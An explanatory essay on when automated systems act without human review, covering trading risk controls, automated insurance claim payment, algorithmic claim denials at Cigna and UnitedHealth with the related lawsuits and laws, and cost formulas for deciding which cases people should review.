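A check on every order before it leaves the firm is the closest equivalent to an advertising budget. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges, and most of it took effect in July 2011. A broker's systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for the firm or a customer, as well as orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

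Suppose a broker sets a $10 million limit, already holds $7 million of shares and has $2 million of orders waiting at exchanges. Its software should refuse a new $1.5 million order, since the total could reach $10.5 million. If the limit left out the waiting orders, as Knight's position limits did, the software would accept the new order.

Knight's positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. At that rate, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router within a second. Even a $300 million limit would have stopped it after about two minutes, with a loss of roughly $20 million if the unwanted shares had lost the same proportion of their value as Knight's final positions did. Knight already had software that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had not done the same for the router. The rule had been in force for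 a year, so a legal duty to limit losses evidently did not guarantee working limits. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

If those checks fail, a firm can still use a kill switch, a control that stops an automated system's output at once. In the European Union, the MiFID II rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have one that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. The rules also require limits on the price, size and number of orders, applied before the orders leave the firm. A kill switch cannot undo trades that have already happened, and if a person has to press it, the loss depends on how long that person takes to understand the problem, which Knight's staff had not done after half an hour.

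Exchanges also set their own limits, which apply to every firm's orders. The pause on 6 May 2010 was triggered by CME's Stop Logic, which pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would push the price too far, in this case by more than 6 points. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place until the exchange sets a new price by auction, as it does at the start of the day.

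The recovery after the five-second pause suggests that the pause helped, but this evidence comes from one afternoon, and prices might have rebounded anyway. The case is somewhat stronger because individual shares, many of which had no comparable pause, kept falling. CME Group (2010) used the episode to argue for similar pauses and uniform price limits in every American stock market, although it was judging its own software.

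Within weeks, the SEC and the stock exchanges were working on trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far, as the SEC's chair told Congress that May. The exchanges later replaced these pauses with price bands, which move with a share's recent average price. Orders cannot trade outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

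American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. They used the 7 percent halt four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the index still closed 12 percent down, so a halt does not stop a fall that has a real cause. A five-second pause is long enough for trading programs to send new orders, but a 15-minute halt also gives people time to read the news, change a program's instructions or switch it off.

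## Insurance claims paid without an adjuster

Software handles most routine American health insurance claims from receipt to payment, but short deadlines can't be the reason. Insurers usually have about a month to pay a properly completed claim before they owe interest. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, doesn't pay an electronic claim until at least the fourteenth day after it arrives. A person would have time to read the claim first.

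Volume is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, receives more than a billion claims a year. Spending five minutes on each would take about 83 million hours, the work of some 46,000 full-time clerks. That would be expensive but possible, unlike reviewing every Visa transaction. But a clerk who read only the claim form would mostly repeat checks that software does faster and more consistently.

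### From the doctor's bill to the payment

Suppose a patient sees a doctor about a sore throat and has a test for strep. The doctor's office sends the insurer a standard electronic form with the patient's membership number, the date, codes for the diagnosis and for each procedure, and the prices. The insurer's system then works through a series of checks:

1. Membership: did the patient have coverage on that date, and does the plan pay for this kind of care?
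2. Duplicates: has the insurer already received a claim for the same patient, doctor, date and procedure? A second X-ray on the same day may be genuine, so doctors can add a code to mark it as a repeat.
3. Coding rules: do the codes make sense together? A surgeon can't usually bill separately for closing an incision, because the price of the operation includes it.
4. Contract price: the doctor charges $290 for the visit and the test, but has agreed to accept $135 from this insurer.
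5. The patient's share: the patient has $50 left of this year's deductible, the amount a member pays before the insurance starts, and owes 20 percent of the rest. That comes to $50 + 0.2 × $85 = $67, which leaves $68 for the insurer.
6. The result: the system pays the claim, denies it or holds it for a person.

Insurers hold many claims for reasons other than suspected fraud. Another insurer may have to pay first, or someone else may be liable because the injury happened at work or in a car accident. The hospital may have billed for a newborn whose parents haven't yet added the baby to their plan. Other common reasons are a missing authorization, a possible duplicate, a procedure with no standard code, a doctor who has no contract with the insurer, and a very large bill.

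Some claims wait because the insurer needs medical records, which still arrive slowly. CAQH, a health-industry group that surveys insurers and medical practices every year, found that medical insurers received 98 percent of claims fully electronically but only 24 percent of attachments, the supporting documents (CAQH, 2025). The share for attachments had been 32 percent a year earlier.

CAQH partly blames a ransomware attack in February 2024 for the industry's slower progress. The attack disabled Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that carries claims between medical practices and insurers. Staff went back to submitting claims by hand, and the backlog reached $14 billion, according to a Reuters headline that CAQH cites. Insurers could not quickly hire enough people to take over from the automated system, so they often paid in advance and processed the claims later.

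### What the automated share counts

Health insurers call straight-through processing auto-adjudication. Software vendors commonly say that about 80 percent of health claims are processed this way. The figure is plausible for routine claims, but it comes from companies that sell the software. It is also easy to confuse with CAQH's 98 percent, which is the share of claims submitted electronically, including those an employee then examines.

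Even an accurate rate can give the wrong impression of how much people still decide. Suppose an insurer pays 80 of 100 claims automatically, at an average of $150, and employees handle the other 20, which average $3,000. The insurer has automated 80 percent of its claims, but those claims account for only 17 percent of the money. The rate also depends on whether the insurer counts denials, and whether it removes a claim from the total when a doctor disputes the payment and an employee has to reopen it.

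Lemonade, an American company that sells home, renters and car insurance through an app, defined automation more precisely in its 2020 stock-market prospectus. Its claims bot paid or declined about a third of claims without human intervention. The bot also took the first report of nearly all claims, which is a much easier job. A company could truthfully advertise either number as its level of automation. Lemonade sold mostly renters insurance at the time, and a stolen laptop is simpler to settle than a house fire, so the one-third figure, now six years old, is a poor guide to other insurers.

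### A stolen coat and a dented car

Lemonade's best-known claim shows how small property claims work. In December 2016, a customer reported the theft of a $979 coat by answering questions in the app and recording a short video. Lemonade says its software took three seconds to check the claim against the policy, run 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approve it and instruct the bank to pay $729, the coat's value minus a $250 deductible.

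The customer could have waited until the next day, but Lemonade was competing on convenience, and speed was also good publicity. An insurer that automates for these reasons can send any doubtful claim to an employee, so it can set a much more cautious threshold for review than a card-issuing bank can.

The checks differ from those in health insurance because there is no hospital to confirm what happened and often no agreed price. Software first checks that the policy was active and covers this kind of loss. A fraud score can then reflect how recently the customer bought the policy, how many claims they have made, and whether the same photograph has appeared in another claim. If the score and the amount claimed are both low enough, the system pays.

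Software can estimate from photographs which parts of a dented car need repair and how many hours the work will take. Photographs don't show damage behind the bumper, but an early underestimate is easy to correct because the garage can ask the insurer for a second payment if it finds more damage once it starts work. Insurers generally leave injury claims to human adjusters, since the final cost may depend on months of treatment and on who caused the accident.

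A limit on the size of each automatic payment caps the loss from one mistake, but not the total loss from many. If the system automatically pays claims below $1,000, and 1,000 people learn how to get past the fraud score and each file a false $900 claim, the insurer loses $900,000. The insurer also needs a limit on total automatic payments, or someone watching for an unusual rise in claims.

### Paying first and auditing later

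Health insurers often can't tell from a claim whether they should pay it. The form lists a diagnosis and a procedure, but the evidence that the patient needed and received the procedure is in the doctor's records. Insurers pay many claims based on the form alone and check some of them afterwards, which the industry calls "pay and chase". Auditors ask the doctor for the records, and if these don't support the bill, the insurer demands the money back or deducts it from the doctor's next payment.

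Reviewing most small medical claims would cost more than it saves. Traditional Medicare's improper payment rate was 6.55 percent in fiscal 2025, or $28.83 billion, according to Fierce Healthcare. Suppose that rate applies to claims of every size, and that it costs $50 to obtain and read the records for one claim. Reviewing a $135 visit would then save at most about $9 on average, and the review would pay for itself only on claims above about $763. Real insurers can do better by choosing suspicious claims, but most small bills would still not be worth reviewing.

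The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, estimates the rate by requesting medical records for a random sample of claims and having reviewers check the payments against Medicare's rules. The 2025 rate covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024, so even the newest were about 18 months old when CMS published it in January 2026. Medicare paid claims automatically despite this delay, which is far longer than the days or weeks banks wait to hear about most card fraud.

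CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) states that the improper payment rate "is not a measure of fraud". The rate includes underpayments and payments that reviewers couldn't judge because the doctor sent too little information. A payment for correct treatment may count as improper only because the doctor can't produce a signed order, while a clinic that invents a visit may pass review if it forges convincing records. Fraud could be well below the improper total, and some of it may not be in that total.

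The rate is evidence of what Medicare accepts by paying before anyone has read the records. It doesn't measure how much worse software is than a person, because a clerk who saw only the form would have approved many of the same claims. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives a larger total, $56.7 billion for 2025, but nearly half of that comes from private Medicare plans and prescription drug coverage, which the government pays for in other ways.

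Recovering overpayments works best when the insurer and the provider expect to keep doing business. If an insurer overpays a hospital by $10,000 this month, it can deduct the money from the hospital's claims next month. If a fraudster has closed the clinic and emptied its bank account, the insurer has nothing to recover the money from.

### Employers who pay for someone else's approvals

Pay and chase, in which an insurer pays claims first and tries to recover wrong payments later, is reasonable when the insurer loses its own money on mistakes. But many large American employers pay their employees' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. In these self-funded plans, the insurer chooses the software and the checks, while the employer pays for wrong approvals.

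In October 2026 six such employers sued UnitedHealth: Kraft Heinz, Whirlpool, Ralph Lauren, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers. They accuse it of routinely using their plans' money to pay false, fraudulent and inflated claims while collecting undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). The case is only weeks old, and the accusations are one side's account. A claims administrator could argue that stricter checks cost money, delay payments to honest doctors and annoy the employees the plan is supposed to serve. That would be a good defence of paying some claims wrongly, but not of charging undisclosed fees.

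Kraft Heinz had already brought a similar case in 2023 against Aetna, which used to run its health plans. That complaint focused more explicitly on automation, alleging that Aetna had approved improper claims, including thousands of duplicates, through an automatic process with no human review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* (2023). If so, the process failed at catching duplicates, one of the simplest checks and one that software should do better than people. Kraft Heinz also said that it asked for its claims data in 2021 and received only an incomplete selection. Employers have the strongest reason to look for errors because they pay for them, but they may be the least able to find them if they don't have the data.

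The complaint also describes how an insurer can recover an overpayment without returning it to the plan that lost it. Suppose Kraft Heinz's plan pays a doctor $1,000 too much. The insurer deducts $1,000 from its next payment to the same doctor, which is for a patient in a different plan. The doctor ends up with the right total, Kraft Heinz is still $1,000 short, and the other plan has saved $1,000. According to Healthcare Dive, Kraft Heinz alleged that the other plan was most often one Aetna insured itself, in which case Aetna kept the saving.

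Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan faces a comparable suit over self-funded plans. In May 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the court should dismiss it, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. However the courts rule, the contracts make the incentive clear enough. An insurer that earns a fee for processing claims saves money by automating them, and has less reason to spend the savings on catching errors it doesn't pay for. The incentive is worse if the insurer also keeps a percentage of whatever it recovers, because it can then earn more by paying a bad claim and recovering the money than by refusing the claim at the start.

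### AI agents and the held claims

Insurers are automating some of the work that the older software passed to people. In 2026 Aetna introduced the second version of its Claims Assist Manager, which uses AI agents on complex claims that need manual review. The agents gather information about the doctor and the patient's eligibility and coverage, which an employee might otherwise have to look up separately. They resolve some problems automatically and recommend the next step for others. Aetna says the system reduces processing time for these claims by more than 20 percent (Chain Drug Review, *Aetna reduces claims processing time by more than 20% with AI*).

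A 20 percent time saving, such as from 30 minutes per claim to 24, suggests that the agents mainly assist staff so far. Aetna has not reported an error rate with the figure, and speed alone is a poor measure of success, since an agent could save time by approving claims that an employee would have questioned. Held claims are also harder than average by design, so an agent's accuracy on routine claims would be weak evidence of how well it resolves a dispute between two insurers over who should pay first.

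Agents that read medical records could make it worthwhile for insurers to review many more claims before paying them. In the earlier example, a $50 review was worthwhile only for claims above about $763. If an agent could do the same review for $2, that threshold would fall to about $31, low enough to include many ordinary visits. However, doctors would have to send far more records, and most attachments still don't arrive electronically. The insurer would save money on wrong payments, but medical practices would do much of the extra work, and honest doctors would wait longer to be paid whenever an agent misread a file.

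## Insurance claims denied by algorithm

An insurer can run a bad denial rule for years without losing money or noticing the errors. When it wrongly denies a claim, the patient gets the bill or goes without treatment, and the insurer usually learns of the mistake only if the patient or doctor appeals. If it wrongly pays a claim, the insurer or the employer whose plan it runs loses money and can try to recover it.

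The harm from a denied claim depends on when the denial comes. Cigna's PxDx system refuses payment after treatment, which leaves the patient, the doctor and the insurer arguing about a bill. A denial before or during treatment may force a sick person to choose between paying for care and going without it. The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns patients who lost coverage for nursing care they still wanted.

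### How PxDx refuses a claim

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, and the diagnoses for which it will cover each one. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list. If they match, the system can approve the claim. If they don't, it marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary and sends it in a batch with many others to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The doctor signs the whole batch electronically.

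ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the same claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 of the claims. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the share it denies is unknown.

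Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the system's design, told ProPublica that small claims had been cheaper for Cigna to pay than to review. Normally a nurse screens a doubtful claim and a medical director then reviews it, which former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars per denial.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It was then paying every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file. Cigna added the test after estimating that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. With an ordinary review, each denial would probably have cost more than it saved.

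PxDx replaced automatic approval with automatic denial for claims that no doctor had been reviewing. When a claim is too small to be worth reading, the insurer's default determines who pays for mistakes. Medicare mostly pays such claims and accepts some losses, while Cigna moved part of the cost of errors to patients.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of them. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to find one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent would appeal a PxDx denial.

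### Cigna's reply and the California case

Cigna (2023) calls PxDx a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when a claim is denied. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them.

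Cigna's PxDx system reviews claims after treatment, which makes it less dangerous than a system that can stop treatment. But faster payment can't be its only purpose, since Cigna had already been paying for a nerve test without review and expected to save money by refusing some of those claims. Cigna also acknowledged in a presentation that patients might pay more.

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to make the decisions. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue, holding that the plans' plain language did not support a reading in which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and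 Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

Drozd was interpreting the plan and, at that stage, had to assume that most of the patients' account was true. He did not find that Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on anyone's claim. He examined one factual question and decided it in Cigna's favor. A Cigna medical officer stated that patients always receive a particular letter after a PxDx denial, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. Those three offered no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd concluded that PxDx had not handled their claims. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified plan terms that clearly entitled them to the money.

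In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The word matters little here, because a fixed list can decide a claim without human judgment just as a neural network can. The list is also much easier to inspect.

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had not yet decided whether the two could represent other patients. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lawyers for both sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments on that question by 29 October. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

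### Whether a signature is a review

A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds has no time to open the patient's file, so the denial is in effect fully automated. The signature is nominal human review, in which a person formally approves each decision but has no real chance to change it.

Muney argues that reviewing each claim separately would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. One could add that people used medical judgment when they wrote the list, and that a doctor who read only the claim form would reach the same answer as the software. This is a good argument for automating checks on whether a code is valid, but a weaker one for automating decisions about medical necessity, which often depends on facts that aren't on the form. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims PxDx sent them lacked even the patient's race and gender. Medicare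 and Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) have a system that automatically stops payment on wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds.

A fast review can still be genuine, because some cases are easy. It would help to know how often reviewers open the file and how often they disagree with the software, but a high rate of agreement could mean either that the rule is excellent or that nobody is checking it. An insurer could find out which by mixing denials it knows to be wrong into each batch and counting how many the doctors catch. If they catch none, removing the requirement for a doctor's signature would not change the outcomes.

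### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Since July 2019, naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has managed post-hospital care for many members of these plans. Much of that care takes place in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover with daily nursing or physical therapy.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in the facility, how much they will improve, how much therapy they will need and where they will go afterwards. The company says the tool also estimates the risk that they will return to hospital.

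About 2,000 care coordinators, whom the company describes as mostly nurses and therapists, work with the patients and the facilities. They use nH Predict to plan for discharge, such as by arranging help at home, and to choose when to check whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. A coordinator can extend coverage but not end it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says that only these doctors deny coverage, that they assess each patient individually against Medicare's criteria, and that they do not rely on nH Predict.

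Even on this account, the tool could affect denials by influencing when coverage is reviewed. Suppose it predicts a 14-day stay for one patient and a 20-day stay for a similar one. If the coordinator schedules reviews to match, the first patient's coverage comes into question six days earlier in the stay. This could happen even if a doctor makes both decisions carefully and never sees the predictions. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule, which limits this effect if they often depart from the suggested dates.

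### The Lokken case

Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The case is named after Gene Lokken, who entered the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth's lawyers accept that he received physical therapy that July, that the company later stopped covering his care, and that someone appealed on his behalf. The two sides disagree about what caused the denial.

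The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who departed from its estimates. They also allege that more than 90 percent of its denials were reversed on appeal, and that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2025) lists these allegations without deciding whether they are true. Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven legal claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides most state law on these plans.

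The two surviving claims rest on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth told members in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care, and the court will decide whether it kept that promise. The court will not decide whether nH Predict is accurate or whether each patient needed more care, so UnitedHealth could lose even if the tool is very accurate.

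Tunheim's opinion, citing a 2024 filing, records that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict", but the 2026 memorandum describes regular use by care coordinators. The earlier denial may have been narrower than the court's short summary of it, perhaps covering only the use of the tool to refuse coverage.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions, though the company does not have to disclose the source code. The *Order* (2026) also requires records of how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations about this care. These records may be the most useful documents in the case, because doctors who are formally allowed to disagree with a prediction may not feel free to do so if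 the company gives them worse evaluations for it.

The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a reason for suspicion, but the company brought in a new contractor, new staff and new procedures along with the tool, so the increase doesn't show which of these changes was responsible. It also doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

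The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth Group again denied the main accusations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Under Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs must ask for certification by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may have changed because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts more time in September and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

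### Why reversal rates mislead

The best public figures on denials cover plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organization KFF, reports that insurers denied 19 percent of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Individual insurers' denial rates ranged from 3 to 36 percent. These figures exclude claims that an insurer first refused but paid after the doctor resubmitted them.

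These figures do not show how often software made the decision, and most of the denials were probably unlike those in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases. Medical necessity made up only 5 percent of the reasons insurers gave. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims and missing information, made up 25 percent, and "other" made up 36 percent. The figures also leave out requests that insurers refused before treatment.

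Patients appealed about 0.3 percent of the denials, and insurers upheld 66 percent of their decisions on appeal. Out of every 1,000 denials, insurers reviewed only about three again and reversed about one.

A high reversal rate can be just as uninformative. Suppose patients appeal 5 of 1,000 denials and win 4. The reversal rate is 80 percent, but the other 995 denials remain unexamined. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.4 percent, if all 995 were correct, to 99.9 percent, if none were.

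Appealed denials are not a random sample either. People are more likely to appeal when the bill is large or their doctor thinks the insurer has made an obvious mistake, which would make appealed denials more likely than average to be wrong. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to pursue them. Some people also don't know their options. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 percent believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert. Insurers can also reverse a denial because of new medical records, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

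A reversal rate is more informative when people appeal a larger share of denials. A congressional committee chair, quoted by ProPublica, said that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization (approval before treatment) and that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. By those figures, Cigna reversed about 16 percent of all these refusals, a substantial share even if every unappealed refusal was correct. The 90 percent figure in the Lokken complaint can't be converted in the same way without the number of appeals.

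A study of a random sample of denials, like Medicare's checks on its payments, would show how often denials are wrong much better than reversal rates do. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published such a study of large Medicare Advantage insurers. Reviewers found that 13 percent of the sampled prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. This is far below the 80 percent or more that reversal rates suggest.

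### Laws that require a clinician's judgment

When Cigna was using its PxDx algorithm, California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' signatures met this requirement. Judge Drozd, assuming the patients' account was true, disagreed, reasoning that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm.

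Newer laws impose more specific duties on clinicians. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. These laws are meant to stop clinicians from approving algorithmic denials without proper review, as well as to restrict the algorithms themselves, but an insurer could still comply on paper while giving its doctors too many cases to read.

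State laws also miss many patients. They generally don't bind employers that fund their own health plans, and KFF notes that such plans cover most insured Americans under 65. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage instead. Since 2024, those rules have required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other suitable professional review a denial before issuing it. In an example very close to the Lokken case, Medicare's guidance allows an insurer to use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but not to end coverage based on the prediction alone.

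There is little evidence yet on whether any of this has reduced wrong denials. KFF found that the denial rate on HealthCare.gov was about the same in 2024 as in 2023, but SB 1120 had not yet taken effect, and the data exclude California's marketplace, which the state runs itself. Insurers on HealthCare.gov will soon also have to report refusals made before treatment. That will fill a large gap in the data, but regulators would also need to know whether software recommended each denial and how long the clinician spent on it.

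Medicare is testing AI in its own approvals. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states, covering a limited set of services it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as certain skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for these services, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for unnecessary care.

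Before WISeR, traditional Medicare required prior authorization for few services. KFF calculates that it refused about 23 percent of requests in 2024, compared with nearly 8 percent in Medicare Advantage. A higher refusal rate under WISeR could mean that the AI is finding waste, or that companies paid out of the savings are refusing care that patients need. Independent reviewers could determine which by examining a random sample of refusals.

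## How firms decide which cases a person should see

Having a person review a case makes sense only if the review costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Suppose a case is bad with probability p. The firm has three options:

- Allowing the case costs pL on average, where L is the loss from a bad case that gets through.
- Refusing it costs (1 − p)B on average, where B is the loss from turning away a good case.
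- Reviewing it costs c, if the reviewer always gets the right answer.

Review is cheaper than allowing when p is above c/L, and cheaper than refusing when p is below 1 − c/B. A person should therefore see the cases for which

c/L < p < 1 − c/B.

If an online shop loses $200 on each fraudulent order it accepts and $40 on each good order it refuses, and each review costs $5, it should review orders with a chance of fraud between 2.5 percent (5/200) and 87.5 percent (1 − 5/40).

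| Chance of fraud | Cost of allowing | Cost of refusing | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | $39.60 | $5 | Allow |
| 10% | $20 | $36 | $5 | Review |
| 50% | $100 | $20 | $5 | Review |
| 95% | $190 | $2 | $5 | Refuse |

The range is wide, but most orders at an ordinary shop are probably below 2.5 percent, so the shop would still allow most of them automatically.

The firm's own losses determine L and B, which can differ greatly from the harm to others. If a wrong denial costs an insurer only $4 because the patient pays the bill, B is less than the $5 price of a review. Denying the claim is then always cheaper for the insurer than reviewing it, even when the claim is almost certainly good.

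### When review never pays

Without reviewers, the shop would refuse an order when its chance of fraud was above B/(L + B), or 16.7 percent. At exactly that point, allowing and refusing both cost $33.33 on average. This is the most that a perfect review can save, so review never pays when

c ≥ LB/(L + B).

For smaller purchases the limit is much lower. If a fraud costs $12 and a wrong refusal costs $6, the limit is $4, so a $5 review is never worthwhile, however uncertain the case. The formula doesn't include the number of cases, so a firm handling ten such purchases a day has as little reason to review them as one handling ten million.

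Delay adds to the cost of a review. If holding an order costs the shop another $10 on average, because some customers cancel, c rises to $15 and the range narrows to between 7.5 and 62.5 percent. If the delay costs $30, c is $35 and the range disappears. At a shop till, every customer would leave before an analyst had finished. The shop would pay for the review and still lose the good sales, so refusing the card at once would always be cheaper.

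Online merchants can often hold an order until someone has checked it, and many do. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments or fraud for merchants in 37 countries. On average, merchants screened 21 percent of online orders by hand, down from 25 percent in 2024, and declined 18 percent of the orders they screened.

More than four out of five manual reviews thus ended in approval, but they can still be worth their cost. In the $200 example, a review is worthwhile even if only one order in 40 is fraudulent. The survey can't show whether merchants review too much, because that depends on the least suspicious orders they review rather than on the average. It also doesn't show how many of the declined orders were fraudulent.

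### Chow's rule and fallible reviewers

The general form of this rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerned pattern-recognition machines. Chow let the machine "reject" a case, leaving it for some other procedure to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version with two possible answers. If every error carries a loss of 1 and every rejection a loss of c, the machine should reject when the probability of the first answer is between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it classifies the case itself when that probability is below 20 percent or above 80 percent. Probabilities of 88 and 96 percent lead to the same decision, so the model has to be accurate mainly near the thresholds.

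Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that the rule is no longer appropriate when a model has estimated the probabilities from data, as every fraud model does. They prefer to choose the thresholds by measuring how many errors of each kind the model makes on known cases. They also distinguish ambiguous cases, which resemble both good and bad ones, from novel cases, which resemble nothing in the training data. A model may give a novel case a confident score, so a firm that sends people only the cases with middle scores can miss it. Detecting novelty usually takes a separate check of how much a case differs from past ones.

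Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they catch a share s of the bad cases they see and wrongly refuse a share f of the good ones. A review then costs

c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fB.

If the shop's reviewers catch 70 percent of frauds and refuse 10 percent of good orders, the range of fraud probabilities worth reviewing shrinks from 2.5–87.5 percent to about 6–32 percent. The upper limit moves more than the lower one because the shop does better to refuse an order with a fraud risk above about 32 percent than to pay a reviewer who might let a fraud through.

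### Too many cases for the staff

The formula assumes that the firm can hire a reviewer whenever a review is worth $5, but in practice the team's size is fixed, at least for the day. A merchant that reviewed 21 percent of its 10,000 daily orders, at five minutes each, would need about 22 full-time reviewers. Hiring more may be difficult, since 52 percent of the senior fraud staff in Visa's survey expected spending on staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years.

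A firm with too few reviewers should rank cases by how much a review would save, which is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)B, minus c. This ranking can differ from one based on fraud score. Reviewing the $200 order with a 10 percent chance of fraud saves $15. Reviewing an order ten times as large, with L at $2,000 and B at $400, saves $55 even if the chance of fraud is only 3 percent.

The range of cases worth reviewing then depends on how busy the reviewers are. If each review displaces another that would have saved $10, its real cost is $15 rather than $5, and the range narrows to 7.5–62.5 percent, just as it did when delay cost $10. On a quiet day, the range widens again. Two identical orders can therefore get different treatment because one arrived during a sale. The firm also needs a default for cases that reviewers don't get to. In this example, the default is to allow those below 16.7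 percent and refuse the rest.

A simpler method is to send a fixed share of cases, such as the least certain 5 percent, to people. This keeps the workload steady, but during an attack the number of doubtful cases may double while the number of reviews stays the same. Hendrickx and colleagues describe thresholds that adjust after each correct or wrong prediction. These work only if the firm soon learns which predictions were wrong, and card fraud can take weeks to discover.

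Firms also have to choose a reviewer. In "learning to defer", a model learns from past decisions which cases people handle better than it does. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than everyone else at every kind of case, the usual methods assign every case to that analyst. The firm would do better to save its best analyst for the cases that others are most likely to get wrong.

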